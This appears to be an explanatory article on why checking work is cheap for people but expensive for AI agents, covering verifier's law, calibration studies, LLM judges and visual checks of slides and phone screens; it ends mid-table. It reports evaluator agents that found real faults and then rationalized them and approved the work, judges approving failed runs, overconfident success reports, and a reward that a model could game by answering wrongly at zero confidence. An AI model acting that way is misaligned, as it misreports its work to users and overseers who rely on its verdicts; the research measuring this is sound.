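# Domains where verification is cheap for humans but expensive for AI agents

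## Why the same check can cost a person little and an AI agent much

Verification means finding out whether a piece of work meets its goal. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop and acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. It has to verify its work to repair its mistakes and tell its user how far to rely on the result. Often this takes almost no effort, as when the agent runs a program's tests. In other kinds of work, a person can judge the result in seconds, while an agent needs expensive tools, cannot reach the evidence, or does not know what counts as good. Examples include checking whether a web page looks right, a game plays well, a valve is shut, or a document fits the way an organisation works.

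An agent that cannot detect a fault tends to report the job as done, and the person who would have spotted the fault at a glance may never look. Writers on verification often conflate the difference in effort between solving a task and checking the solution with the difference in effort between a person and an agent doing the same check.

### Solving against checking

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei starts from tasks that take far more work to solve than to check, such as sudoku puzzles. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, yet any layperson can soon see whether it works. Other tasks lack this asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

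From this Wei derives what he calls verifier's law: the more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train an AI to do it. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by degree, beyond passing or failing them.

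The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a verifier scores them, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. The model learns more per hour when scoring is fast and accurate. Wei points out as evidence that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, and that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than it looks. As he also says, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few cases that could count against the law.

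The amount of work a check takes can also change. Once someone has written an answer key for a competition problem or a good test suite for code, every later check takes little effort.

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted how often the language model GLM-4.5 called its tools on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that may require a search through hundreds of websites. The model made about 75 calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one.

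Critics object that checking is not always easier than solving. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. They argue that checking seems easier because people mostly meet problems whose answers they can check. Reviewing a paper feels easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error.

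The usual reply is that a person who delegates work can send back anything unclear, and that a flaw is normally easy to confirm once pointed out. This works better when someone is looking for the flaw and wants to report it than when a tired reader approves plausible output. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on research that people hand to agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. A researcher who writes the analysis comes to understand it along the way, whereas a checker has to rebuild that understanding, which takes more work the deeper the chain of inference. Wei claims an asymmetry only for some tasks, so the objection applies more to the slogan people have made of his essay than to the essay itself.

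### A person's check against an agent's check

A check can be quick for a person and impossible for an AI agent, whether or not checking is quicker than doing the task. For example, salting a soup and tasting it each take a person a second, but an agent can't taste the soup.

Wei's website example mixes the two comparisons. The engineers' years against the layperson's minute is solving against checking. But the layperson also brings eyes, a phone, an account and long experience of using apps. To reach the same verdict on the same site, an agent has to do roughly the following:

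1. Start the application or reach its address, and log in to an account with realistic data in it.
2. Open a browser through an automation library, load the page, wait for it to finish drawing, and clear any dialog that blocks the next action.
3. Take screenshots and interpret them, or read the page's underlying code, which may not make plain that one element covers another.
4. Choose which of the many possible paths to try, then click, type and look again after each action.
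5. Reload the page to see whether the result survived, and query the server and the database.
6. Compare each observation with what should have happened, and decide whether a difference is a fault.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a system of this kind in March 2026. One agent built web applications, and a separate evaluator agent clicked through them using the browser library Playwright and also tested the server and database. One stage of one project had 27 criteria to test. In a related experiment on page design, 5 to 15 rounds of building and criticism took up to four hours, partly because the evaluator navigated a live page. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults, then rationalized them and approved the work.

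Those were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The developer Simon Willison writes that coding agents use browser automation extremely well, so operating the browser may already have been the easy part. The number of steps and the judgement at the end account for more of the cost.

A layperson's quick check can also miss faults. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026) opens with the example of a button that looks right but saves the wrong record. Someone glancing at the page would miss the fault, while an agent with access to the database can catch it with one query. The person's advantage is in checking what the page shows and how it feels to use.

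Keeping the comparisons separate also shows how two seemingly conflicting claims can both be right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely adopted AI products clustered in chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can verify the output in seconds. Marc Brooker (2026), in *What's Easy Now?*, argues that system software will become easy for coding agents because automated tests and formal specifications can give them feedback, while user interfaces will stay hard because they need human judgement. A web page is among the easiest things to get right when a person is there to check the model's work, but an agent working on the same page alone lacks its easiest way to verify the result.

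Some checks are slow or dangerous for humans and AI agents alike. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test. Catalini and colleagues include this delay in their model, where the human cost of verifying a task equals the expert's wage, times the time until the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. Experience lets an expert anticipate some outcomes, but it helps little in predicting a diet's effect on a whole population. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds tasks that would be dangerous to check, such as research on keeping very powerful AI safe, which nobody can confirm directly without building such an AI.

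Other checks are easier for machines. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that tests every step of a formal proof, can get through a proof that would take a human referee weeks. Which checks are easier for people also changes over time. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, relied on tasks that were easy for people and hard for AI, until machine learning systems could do them too. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes the reverse, tests that an AI agent passes and a person cannot finish in time.

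### What a reliable verdict costs

The price of a single model call says little about what a check costs, because a wrong verdict has a price as well. The verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a verdict of "correct" on faulty work, and a false alarm is a verdict of "faulty" on correct work. The full cost is then:

**Cost of a reliable verdict = access cost + inspection cost + (chance of a false pass × its loss) + (chance of a false alarm × its loss)**

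Access cost covers reaching the evidence, and inspection cost covers examining it. Both chances are calculated over all the work submitted for checking, so they depend on how often that work is faulty.

Suppose an online shop keeps changing its checkout page, and one version in five is faulty (all numbers here are invented). Passing a faulty version loses $200 in orders, and rejecting a good one wastes $10 of a developer's time. A person paid $60 an hour looks at the page for 18 seconds, misses 5% of the faulty versions and rejects 2.5% of the good ones. An agent can send one screenshot to a model for a total of five cents, but it misses 40% of the faulty versions and rejects 5% of the good ones. If it runs a full browser session instead, the check costs $4, and the agent misses 15% of the faulty versions and still rejects 5% of the good ones.

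| Verifier | Access | Inspection | False passes | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's glance | $0.10 | $0.30 | 1% × $200 = $2.00 | 2% × $10 = $0.20 | $2.60 |
| Agent, one screenshot | $0.01 | $0.04 | 8% × $200 = $16.00 | 4% × $10 = $0.40 | $16.45 |
| Agent, browser session | $1.50 | $2.50 | 3% × $200 = $6.00 | 4% × $10 = $0.40 | $10.40 |

The screenshot call costs an eighth as much as the glance, but its verdict costs six times as much, almost entirely because of false passes. The ranking therefore depends on how much a false pass loses. If it lost less than about $2, the screenshot would be the cheapest option. The browser session is cheaper than the screenshot only when a false pass loses more than about $79.

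The share of faulty work matters just as much. If one version in a hundred were faulty, the glance would cost about $0.75, the screenshot $1.35 and the browser session $4.80, so the browser session, the agent's most careful check, would be the worst value. Anthropic saw something similar when it moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks that the newer model handled reliably alone, but it was still worth its cost on tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

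### Three causes

An agent's verdict can cost more than a person's for three reasons, and each raises a different part of the sum.

An agent with a **perception limit** has the evidence but does not read it reliably. For example, a screenshot shows a "Pay now" button covering the last digit of the price, but the model's output describes the page as tidy. Inspecting the page still takes little effort, but the verdict is more likely to be wrong.

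An **access limit** means the agent cannot obtain the evidence, or can do so only with great effort or expense. A tenant can check whether the valve behind the washing machine is shut by reaching in and feeling the lever. An agent needs a camera, a sensor, or a person to check for it.

An **unwritten standard** is a criterion for good work that certain people know but haven't recorded anywhere the agent can read. For example, everyone at a small charity knows that one donor dislikes any mention of how much she gave. The agent writes her a thank-you letter that mentions the amount, and it can't tell that this is a mistake because the letter is excellent by every rule the agent has.

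Removing one of these causes can still leave another in place. A photo of the valve solves the access problem, but the agent still has to tell whether the lever lies along the pipe or across it.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides hard-to-check work differently, using a mathematical definition of reliability. Let X be the input a model receives and Y the output it should produce. The reliability ceiling is R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y), where H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the right output and I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the input removes. No model of any size can exceed this ceiling, because processing an input cannot add information to it. The shortfall, 1 − R*, has two parts. The resolvable gap comes from missing context that someone could supply, such as a codebase or a further medical test. The subjective gap remains when there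 is no fixed right answer, as in creative writing. Tasks with neither gap are "fully verifiable", tasks with only a resolvable gap are "ideally verifiable", and tasks with a subjective gap are "unverifiable".

If Y is the verdict on a piece of work, an access limit belongs to the resolvable gap. So does most of an unwritten standard, since the charity's staff could write their rule down. A perception limit does not lower the ceiling, because the model received the information but lost it while forming its internal representation of the input. A better model can therefore fix a perception limit, but fixing the other two requires someone to supply the missing information.

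*Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task "fuzzy" if its goal is either unclear or clear but hard to check. *LLM verification* (2025) counts properties as cheap to verify if their truth depends on human judgement and expensive if it depends on the world. That ordering assumes a human verifier. For an agent, properties that depend on human judgement can be the more expensive ones to verify, because the agent has to find a person and ask.

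*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) sets subjective work aside and sorts the rest by whether checking takes less effort than solving. Where the two take about the same effort, as in translation, the post calls using a second model to check the first circular, which is too strong as a general rule. Anthropic found that a separate evaluator was far easier to make sceptical than an agent judging its own work, so a second model can help even when it is no more capable. It adds little if both models lack the same evidence.

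### Calibration and discrimination

It is impractical to give every piece of work the most careful check, so an agent's stated confidence often determines which pieces get one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures two separate qualities of that confidence, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that about 80% of the tasks it rates 80% likely to succeed do succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, whatever the average level. The paper measures it by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

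An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives an example from an experiment in which people judged whether cells were blast cells. Half the cells were, so someone who answered "50%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but their answers wouldn't help anyone identify the blast cells. An agent that succeeds half the time, and reports 95% confidence on every task it gets right and 85% on every task it gets wrong, has perfect discrimination, since a cut-off at 90% separates all the good work from the bad. But it is poorly calibrated, because its confidence averages 90% and its success rate is 50%.

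The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. An agent that always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25 and the second agent scores about 0.36, although the second agent is much more useful to someone who knows where to put the cut-off. Finding that cut-off requires a record of which tasks failed.

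Agents whose confidence has been measured tend strongly towards overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), for instance, a GPT model estimated its chance of success on finished coding tasks at 73% on average, but its actual success rate was 35%.

An agent's confidence can also be accurate on average but far too high for one kind of task. Suppose an agent estimates an 80% chance of success on each of a hundred tasks. It succeeds on 76 of the 80 coding tasks but only 4 of the 20 page layouts. Its overall success rate matches its estimate exactly, yet its success rate on layouts is only 20%. If it never learns about the sixteen failed layouts, then layout is a blind spot, meaning a kind of task in which an agent is clearly overconfident and receives no feedback that would correct it.

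## How missing feedback leaves an agent overconfident

An agent can develop a blind spot in training, where developers mostly reward work that a machine can grade. The blind spot continues in use, where the agent gets feedback on only some of its mistakes.

### From training to uncorrected mistakes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This works for mathematics, and automated tests can check code in a similar way. Open-ended work has no reference answer, so developers train a reward model on a large set of human preferences and use its scores instead. A reward model can score any response, but it predicts which response people would prefer, so its score is weak evidence of whether a layout breaks on an untested phone.

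Developers can fit an agent's confidence only to outcomes that somebody recorded. Let p be the agent's true chance of success on some kind of task, and c the confidence it states. Its expected Brier score on that kind of task is

**p(1 − p) + (c − p)²**

which is lowest when c equals p. Training an agent to lower its Brier score therefore pulls c towards p, but only for the kinds of task in the record. A kind of task with no recorded outcomes adds nothing to the total, so the agent's confidence there is whatever it carries over from other tasks.

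During a task, the agent estimates its success from the evidence it can access, such as its own code, test output or a screenshot. A fault that does not show up in that evidence does not lower the estimate.

The agent or its developer then has to learn of the mistake. When a test fails, the agent sees the result in its next step. But when a client moves an overlapping button herself, neither the agent nor its developer is told, and if the system logs work as accepted unless someone complains, it records the failure as a success.

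### A worked example

Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks in two domains, A and B, and states 80% confidence on each task. It sees the outcomes in A but not in B.

| | Domain A | Domain B | All work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Outcomes seen | Yes | No | 90% |
| Successes | 720 (80%) | 40 (40%) | 760 (76%) |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 40 points | 4 points |

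The agent is perfectly calibrated on everything it sees. Measured against the complete record, it is only 4 points too confident overall, but domain B accounts for 60 of the 240 failures with just a tenth of the work.

Even with a complete record, a developer who looks only at the overall average has little incentive to fix this. The agent's overall Brier score is 0.184, and lowering its confidence in B to the correct 40% would improve the score only to 0.168. The developer would find the problem much faster by grading a sample from each domain separately.

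An incomplete record can make an agent more overconfident. If clients report one in ten of the failures in B, and the system counts the unreported ones as successes, B appears to have a 94% success rate. A developer who recalibrated the agent on that log would raise its confidence in B, where it fails ten times as often as the log shows.

Averages can also hide overconfidence within a single long task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. Pooling the estimates from all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

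### What coding agents predict about their own work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* measured self-assessment on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across four files in real software projects. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and tests determined which patches worked. For each model, separate agents running on that model estimated the chance of success before the work, with only the task and the project's files; at three points during the work; and afterwards, with the finished patch. They could read files but couldn't see the test results.

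The table gives the average estimates. The figure in brackets is discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

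The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

Discrimination was slightly lower for all three models when the agent saw the finished patch, even though it had more information than before. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that the patch added nothing useful. The researchers suspect anchoring, in which a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task was.

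One task, for example, was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the solution needed an exact Chromium setting that was hard to know without an outside reference. After seeing the patch, it judged the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The code was well organised, but the agent could not tell from reading it whether the setting was right.

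Confidence usually fell during the work, but it fell for successes and failures alike. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, passing its true success rate in between. At that point Claude would have appeared well calibrated, even though it had almost no ability to tell which tasks would fail.

The bug-finding prompt told the agent to look for edge cases and gaps before estimating the chance that a patch was correct. In one task where the patch was wrong, a reviewer with the ordinary prompt saw a small, plausible addition to a list of fields and gave it 85%. The bug-finding reviewer traced the field further, noticed that a later function left it out of the output, and gave the patch 25%.

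The prompt's average effect, though, varied by model. GPT's estimates dropped by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so the prompt lowered its confidence without making it better at distinguishing successes from failures. A simple formula fitted to the known outcomes corrected GPT's confidence far better. Gemini's estimates dropped by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on failures suggest that the search found some real faults, although the gap between successes and failures is not statistically significant for either model. The longer review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

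Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the results. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points above Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own, and both were overconfident about both sets. Asking several models did not help much either. Before attempting the tasks, all three models gave the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of them, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

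### When agents do learn of their failures

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether telling a model about its failures is enough to correct its overconfidence. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for a Python task that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The model estimated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result of every contract it accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

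All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures, but some adjusted much more than others. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat, and by the fifth contract was accepting about half the offers. Its profit rose because it took fewer risks, not because it got better at telling which tasks it could do. The models had at most eight earlier results to learn from, which is a short record, but it was enough for half the failures to be visible.

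The models' decisions were also roughly rational given their estimates. If a model wrongly estimates an 80% chance of success, accepting the contract is rational, because at those odds it would pay off more often than not. Most of the lost money therefore came from the inaccurate estimates.

In a separate experiment on longer coding tasks, ten models estimated their chances after every tool call. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they failed. In the SWE-bench Pro study, by contrast, confidence fell. The two studies used different models and set-ups. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about itself, whereas the SWE-bench Pro study had a separate agent examine the partial work for signs of confusion.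 Doing the work may itself encourage optimism, but neither study isolates that effect.

### Judges that approve too much

Where no program can grade the work, developers often use another model as the judge. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on about 1,300 recordings of agents using websites and desktop software. The judges were far better at approving successes than at catching failures:

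| Judge | Successful runs approved | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% |

The researchers call this tendency agreement bias. In one case, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It picked the first search result without sorting by price, and the judge approved. The bias was weaker in stronger models, but it persisted across 28 versions of the prompt and when the judge and the agent came from different model families. Taking a majority vote among several verdicts did not help either. On failed runs in one web benchmark, a single verdict was correct only 48% of the time, so the majority was often wrong too.

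A judge that approves failed runs deprives an agent of the feedback it needs. When agents retried web tasks after receiving correct verdicts, their success rate rose by up to 21 points over three rounds. With an ordinary model as the judge, progress soon stopped because the agent had no reason to change a run the judge had approved.

Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge describe what a good run would look like before it saw what the agent had done. GPT-5 then caught 87% of failures, and agents that retried gained up to 10 points. As with the estimates made before a patch existed, judgement improved when the model considered the task before seeing a plausible attempt.

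### Training confidence on real outcomes

A more direct remedy is to reward the agent during training for stating its confidence accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent estimated its chance of completing the task. After the attempt ended, the training process scored each estimate against the actual result.

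The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and success rate across confidence bands, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from learning that success was rare. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts.

Some of the improvement was more useful. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent became better able to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. On ALFWorld, it did not become measurably better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, although a second text environment showed some early signs of this.

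Hathidara also trained a control agent that was rewarded for completing tasks and for stating its confidence in the right format, but not for the accuracy of that confidence. Its calibration error stayed at 0.43. An agent can therefore receive plenty of feedback on its work without receiving any on its confidence.

A reward that combines accuracy and calibration needs careful design. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tried a reward equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A wrong answer with 0% confidence then scores 0, the same as a correct answer with 0% confidence, so an agent can avoid any penalty by answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. In a three-billion-parameter model, calibration error on one set of questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. With a revised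 reward that always scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one, accuracy was 46% and calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.30.

These methods all require data on which attempts succeeded, so they can correct an agent's confidence only on tasks that someone can grade. For domain B in the worked example, a developer would first have to collect the missing outcomes.

### Is missing feedback a cause of its own?

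Agents are also overconfident in coding and mathematics, where automatic grading is plentiful, so missing feedback cannot be the only cause. Another explanation is that rewarding correct answers may itself raise confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B on automatically graded mathematics problems. Its average confidence on a competition test rose from about 88% to over 98%, and its overconfidence grew even though its answers improved.

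In their explanation, a model that receives a reward of 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any wrong one maximises its expected reward by putting all its probability on correct answers. Spreading that probability over several correct answers doesn't increase the reward, so one optimal solution is to produce a single correct answer with certainty. The model then carries this near-certainty over to similar problems where the same approach is wrong. This argument concerns the probability a model assigns to its own output, which can differ from the confidence it states when asked.

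*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) adds a practical obstacle, which is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces sometimes. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each question and found no well-calibrated ones to reward. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, gave much better calibration but improved accuracy less.

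Comparing domains does not establish whether missing feedback makes agents overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) found GPT-5.1 overconfident on simulated shopping, household tasks and websites, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. The three coding models had errors from 0.37 to 0.66 after seeing their patches, so overconfidence was no worse outside coding. But Matsnev's tasks also had automatic grading. Differences in difficulty also distort such comparisons, because an agent that always gives itself a 75% chance of success looks more overconfident on tasks where it succeeds less often.

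The coding results are also weaker evidence against the feedback explanation than they first appear. In the SWE-bench Pro study, the agents making the estimates could not see the test results, so they lacked feedback even though coding usually provides plenty of it. Ordinary training on code also rewards working programs without scoring the model's confidence in them. The contract experiment is the better counterexample, because the models learned of their failures directly and remained overconfident.

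To test whether missing feedback itself adds to overconfidence, researchers could train copies of the same model on two kinds of task that they can grade without showing the model the results. Half the copies would receive outcomes only for the first kind, and the other half only for the second. If missing feedback matters, each copy should be more overconfident on the kind whose outcomes it never received. If overconfidence is a general product of training, it should be about equal on both. Copies would also be less skilled at the tasks without outcomes, so researchers would have to compare tasks with equal success rates.

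None of these studies ran that experiment. Xuan and colleagues came closest by comparing a small model's confidence with and without tools, using only questions it got wrong in every condition. After training with web search, its average confidence in those wrong answers rose from 88% to 95% on one set of questions and from 86% to 97% on another. After training with a code interpreter, it fell from 97% to between 87% and 89% on three sets of mathematics problems.

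They attribute the contrast to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the agent treats having searched as a reason to trust its answer. The contrast fits this explanation, but the search questions were factual and the code questions mathematical, so the subject changed along with the tool. Both sets of questions also had graded answers in training, so the comparison bears only on feedback during the work. A separate effect from ungraded training is plausible but unproven.

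### Does skill carry over to work that nobody grades?

On an optimistic view, missing feedback matters little because skill learned on gradable tasks carries over to other tasks. If training on mathematics also makes an agent better at page layout, the agent will make fewer layout mistakes, even if it gets no feedback on the ones that remain.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far skill transfers by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. Another model judged the open-ended conversations by comparing the responses with those of a reference model.

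| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 4% | 27% |
| Mathematics, automatic grading | 80% | 30% | 64% |
| Chat, reward model | 79% | 61% | 79% |

The results offer some support to both sides. Training on mathematics alone greatly improved conversation, so skill does carry over, but the improvement levelled off well below the results of training on conversation directly. A model trained on 46 times as many gradable questions, drawn from many subjects, scored about the same on conversation as the model trained on mathematics. In the other direction, the model trained on conversation almost matched the mathematics-trained model at mathematics without ever seeing a reference answer.

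These results suggest that some human judgement about open-ended work is more useful than a great deal of additional automatic grading. They do not show that an agent can do without human judgement, because the reward model had itself learned from human preferences. The results also call for some caution because the judge was a model, although the gap remained when Yin and colleagues adjusted for response length and formatting.

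Improving an agent's skill reduces its overconfidence by less if its confidence rises too. In the worked example, raising the success rate in domain B from 40% to 60% would cut the agent's overconfidence there from 40 points to 20. If the same training also raised its stated confidence from 80% to 95%, the agent would still be 35 points too confident.

Good calibration may carry over as well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added a Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers and found better calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents on two sets of questions and tested them on a third, where the smallest model's calibration error was 0.19, compared with 0.61 after ordinary training. But all these questions had known answers, which are needed to measure calibration. To learn whether calibration also improves on work such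 as page layout, someone would have to grade enough of that work.

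## Checking by eye: screens, slides and charts

Checking whether a page looks right requires seeing it, which an agent can do by turning its work into an image and reading the image. Several studies from 2026 measured how well this works on phone screens, slides and charts. The models missed many faults and reported a great many on pages that had none.

### Why correct code can look wrong

A slide file records the position, size and font of a text box and the words inside it, but not normally where each line ends. The program that draws the slide calculates the line breaks from the width of the letters in whatever font it has available. An agent can therefore put the right words in the right box and still produce a heading that wraps onto a second line and covers the picture below. Browsers lay out text on web pages in much the same way.

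*PPTBench* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild flow diagrams as editable PowerPoint slides, working from pictures of 500 diagrams in scientific papers. It covers ten models in 36 combinations of model, agent software and reasoning effort. An automatic judge rejected any slide that was invalid, largely illegible or wrong about the process, for example because an arrow pointed the wrong way. It then took points off the rest for visual defects. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra at high effort, averaged 77 points out of 100, and the median was 24.

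Only 32% of the 18,000 slides reached the scoring stage for visual defects. Text problems accounted for 53% of the points those slides lost. The largest single deduction was for unexpected line wrapping, which the judge found on about a third of the scored slides.

Checking the file alone can miss such defects. For *EditPPT*, Kim, Jung and Choo (2026) built a slide-editing agent and a benchmark that compares the properties of the objects on each slide before and after an edit. They looked at 3,149 slides whose appearance had changed and found a new visible defect on 116 of them (3.7%). Of the 272 editing tasks that the benchmark counted as successes, 12 included a defective slide. In one translated lecture, the English text was longer than the Korean original and ran into a picture, but the object properties did not show the collision.

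### The steps of a visual check

An agent has to go through six steps to check and correct the look of its own work, and each can fail in a different way:

1. Render the file. The agent's renderer may have different fonts from the user's, so text that fits in the test can overflow on the user's computer.
2. Capture an image. A screenshot shows one screen in one state, and leaves out whatever is further down the page or behind a menu.
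3. Read the image. The model may overlook a small difference, such as letters that sit slightly too close together.
4. Locate the fault. The model may notice that something is wrong but blame the wrong element.
5. Repair it. The agent may change the wrong thing, or keep repeating a change that does not work.
6. Look again. The agent has to notice any new damage and decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues describe a failure at the fifth step. An agent that had to add a "Status" column to a table added it but left the heading blank. The validator in this case read the slide's data, not its image. It detected the blank cell and called for the tool that writes text into cells, but on every retry the agent added the column again.

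In 2025, agents usually didn't check their finished work by eye. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes an OpenAI benchmark in which models create the documents, slides and spreadsheets that people in 44 occupations produce. GPT-5 often lost to human experts because of obvious formatting errors. It could read images, but it inspected its finished files in only 15% of runs.

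The researchers prompted the agent to convert every page to an image, look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read, fix any problem and start again. The share of runs with an inspection rose to 97%, but the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%.

Inspection may not explain all of that drop, because the prompt also gave advice on fonts, graphics and special characters. The black squares that had spoiled over half of GPT-5's PDFs disappeared, but the prompt had banned a type of hyphen that displays badly on some computers, and that ban alone may have removed them. Overall, experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often than before.

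This result is now old. The best model in the original test matched or beat the human expert in 48% of comparisons, and a 2026 poster on *GDPval* reports about 74% for the best later model.

In the more recent slide-rebuilding test, the average score also correlated strongly with how often the agent looked at its slide (0.88 across 27 of the combinations), but only weakly with how often it edited the slide (0.25). Wang and colleagues warn that this does not prove that looking helps, since agents with a higher reasoning setting both look more and perform better. Some models also benefit much more from looking than others. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna each looked between six and seven times per slide, but Sol scored 49 and Luna 31.

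### Finding faults on phone screens

In *ScreenProof*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the reading and locating steps in isolation. A model received one phone screenshot, without the page's code or a reference design, and had to draw a box around every fault or report that the page was clean.

The researchers made the faults by changing one thing in the code of a good page, so they knew exactly which element was wrong. Their main test has 2,765 screenshots:

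- 920 have a general fault, such as text that runs off the screen or a button too small to tap.
- 1,238 have one element that breaks the page's own style, such as a square button among round ones.
- 607 are clean, of which 120 are real screenshots and 487 are pages generated by AI.

The clean pages matter as much as the faulty ones, because a model that reports a fault everywhere would otherwise seem to miss nothing.

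The main score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that mark a real fault, and recall is the share of real faults that the model boxes. A box counts only if it overlaps closely with the faulty element. Then:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A model that drew only correct boxes but found just 10% of the faults would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18.

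The table shows five frontier models and ProofJudge, a small model that the researchers trained for this task.

| Model | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | General faults found | Style faults found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 0.30 |
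| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 22% | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 20% | 0.22 |
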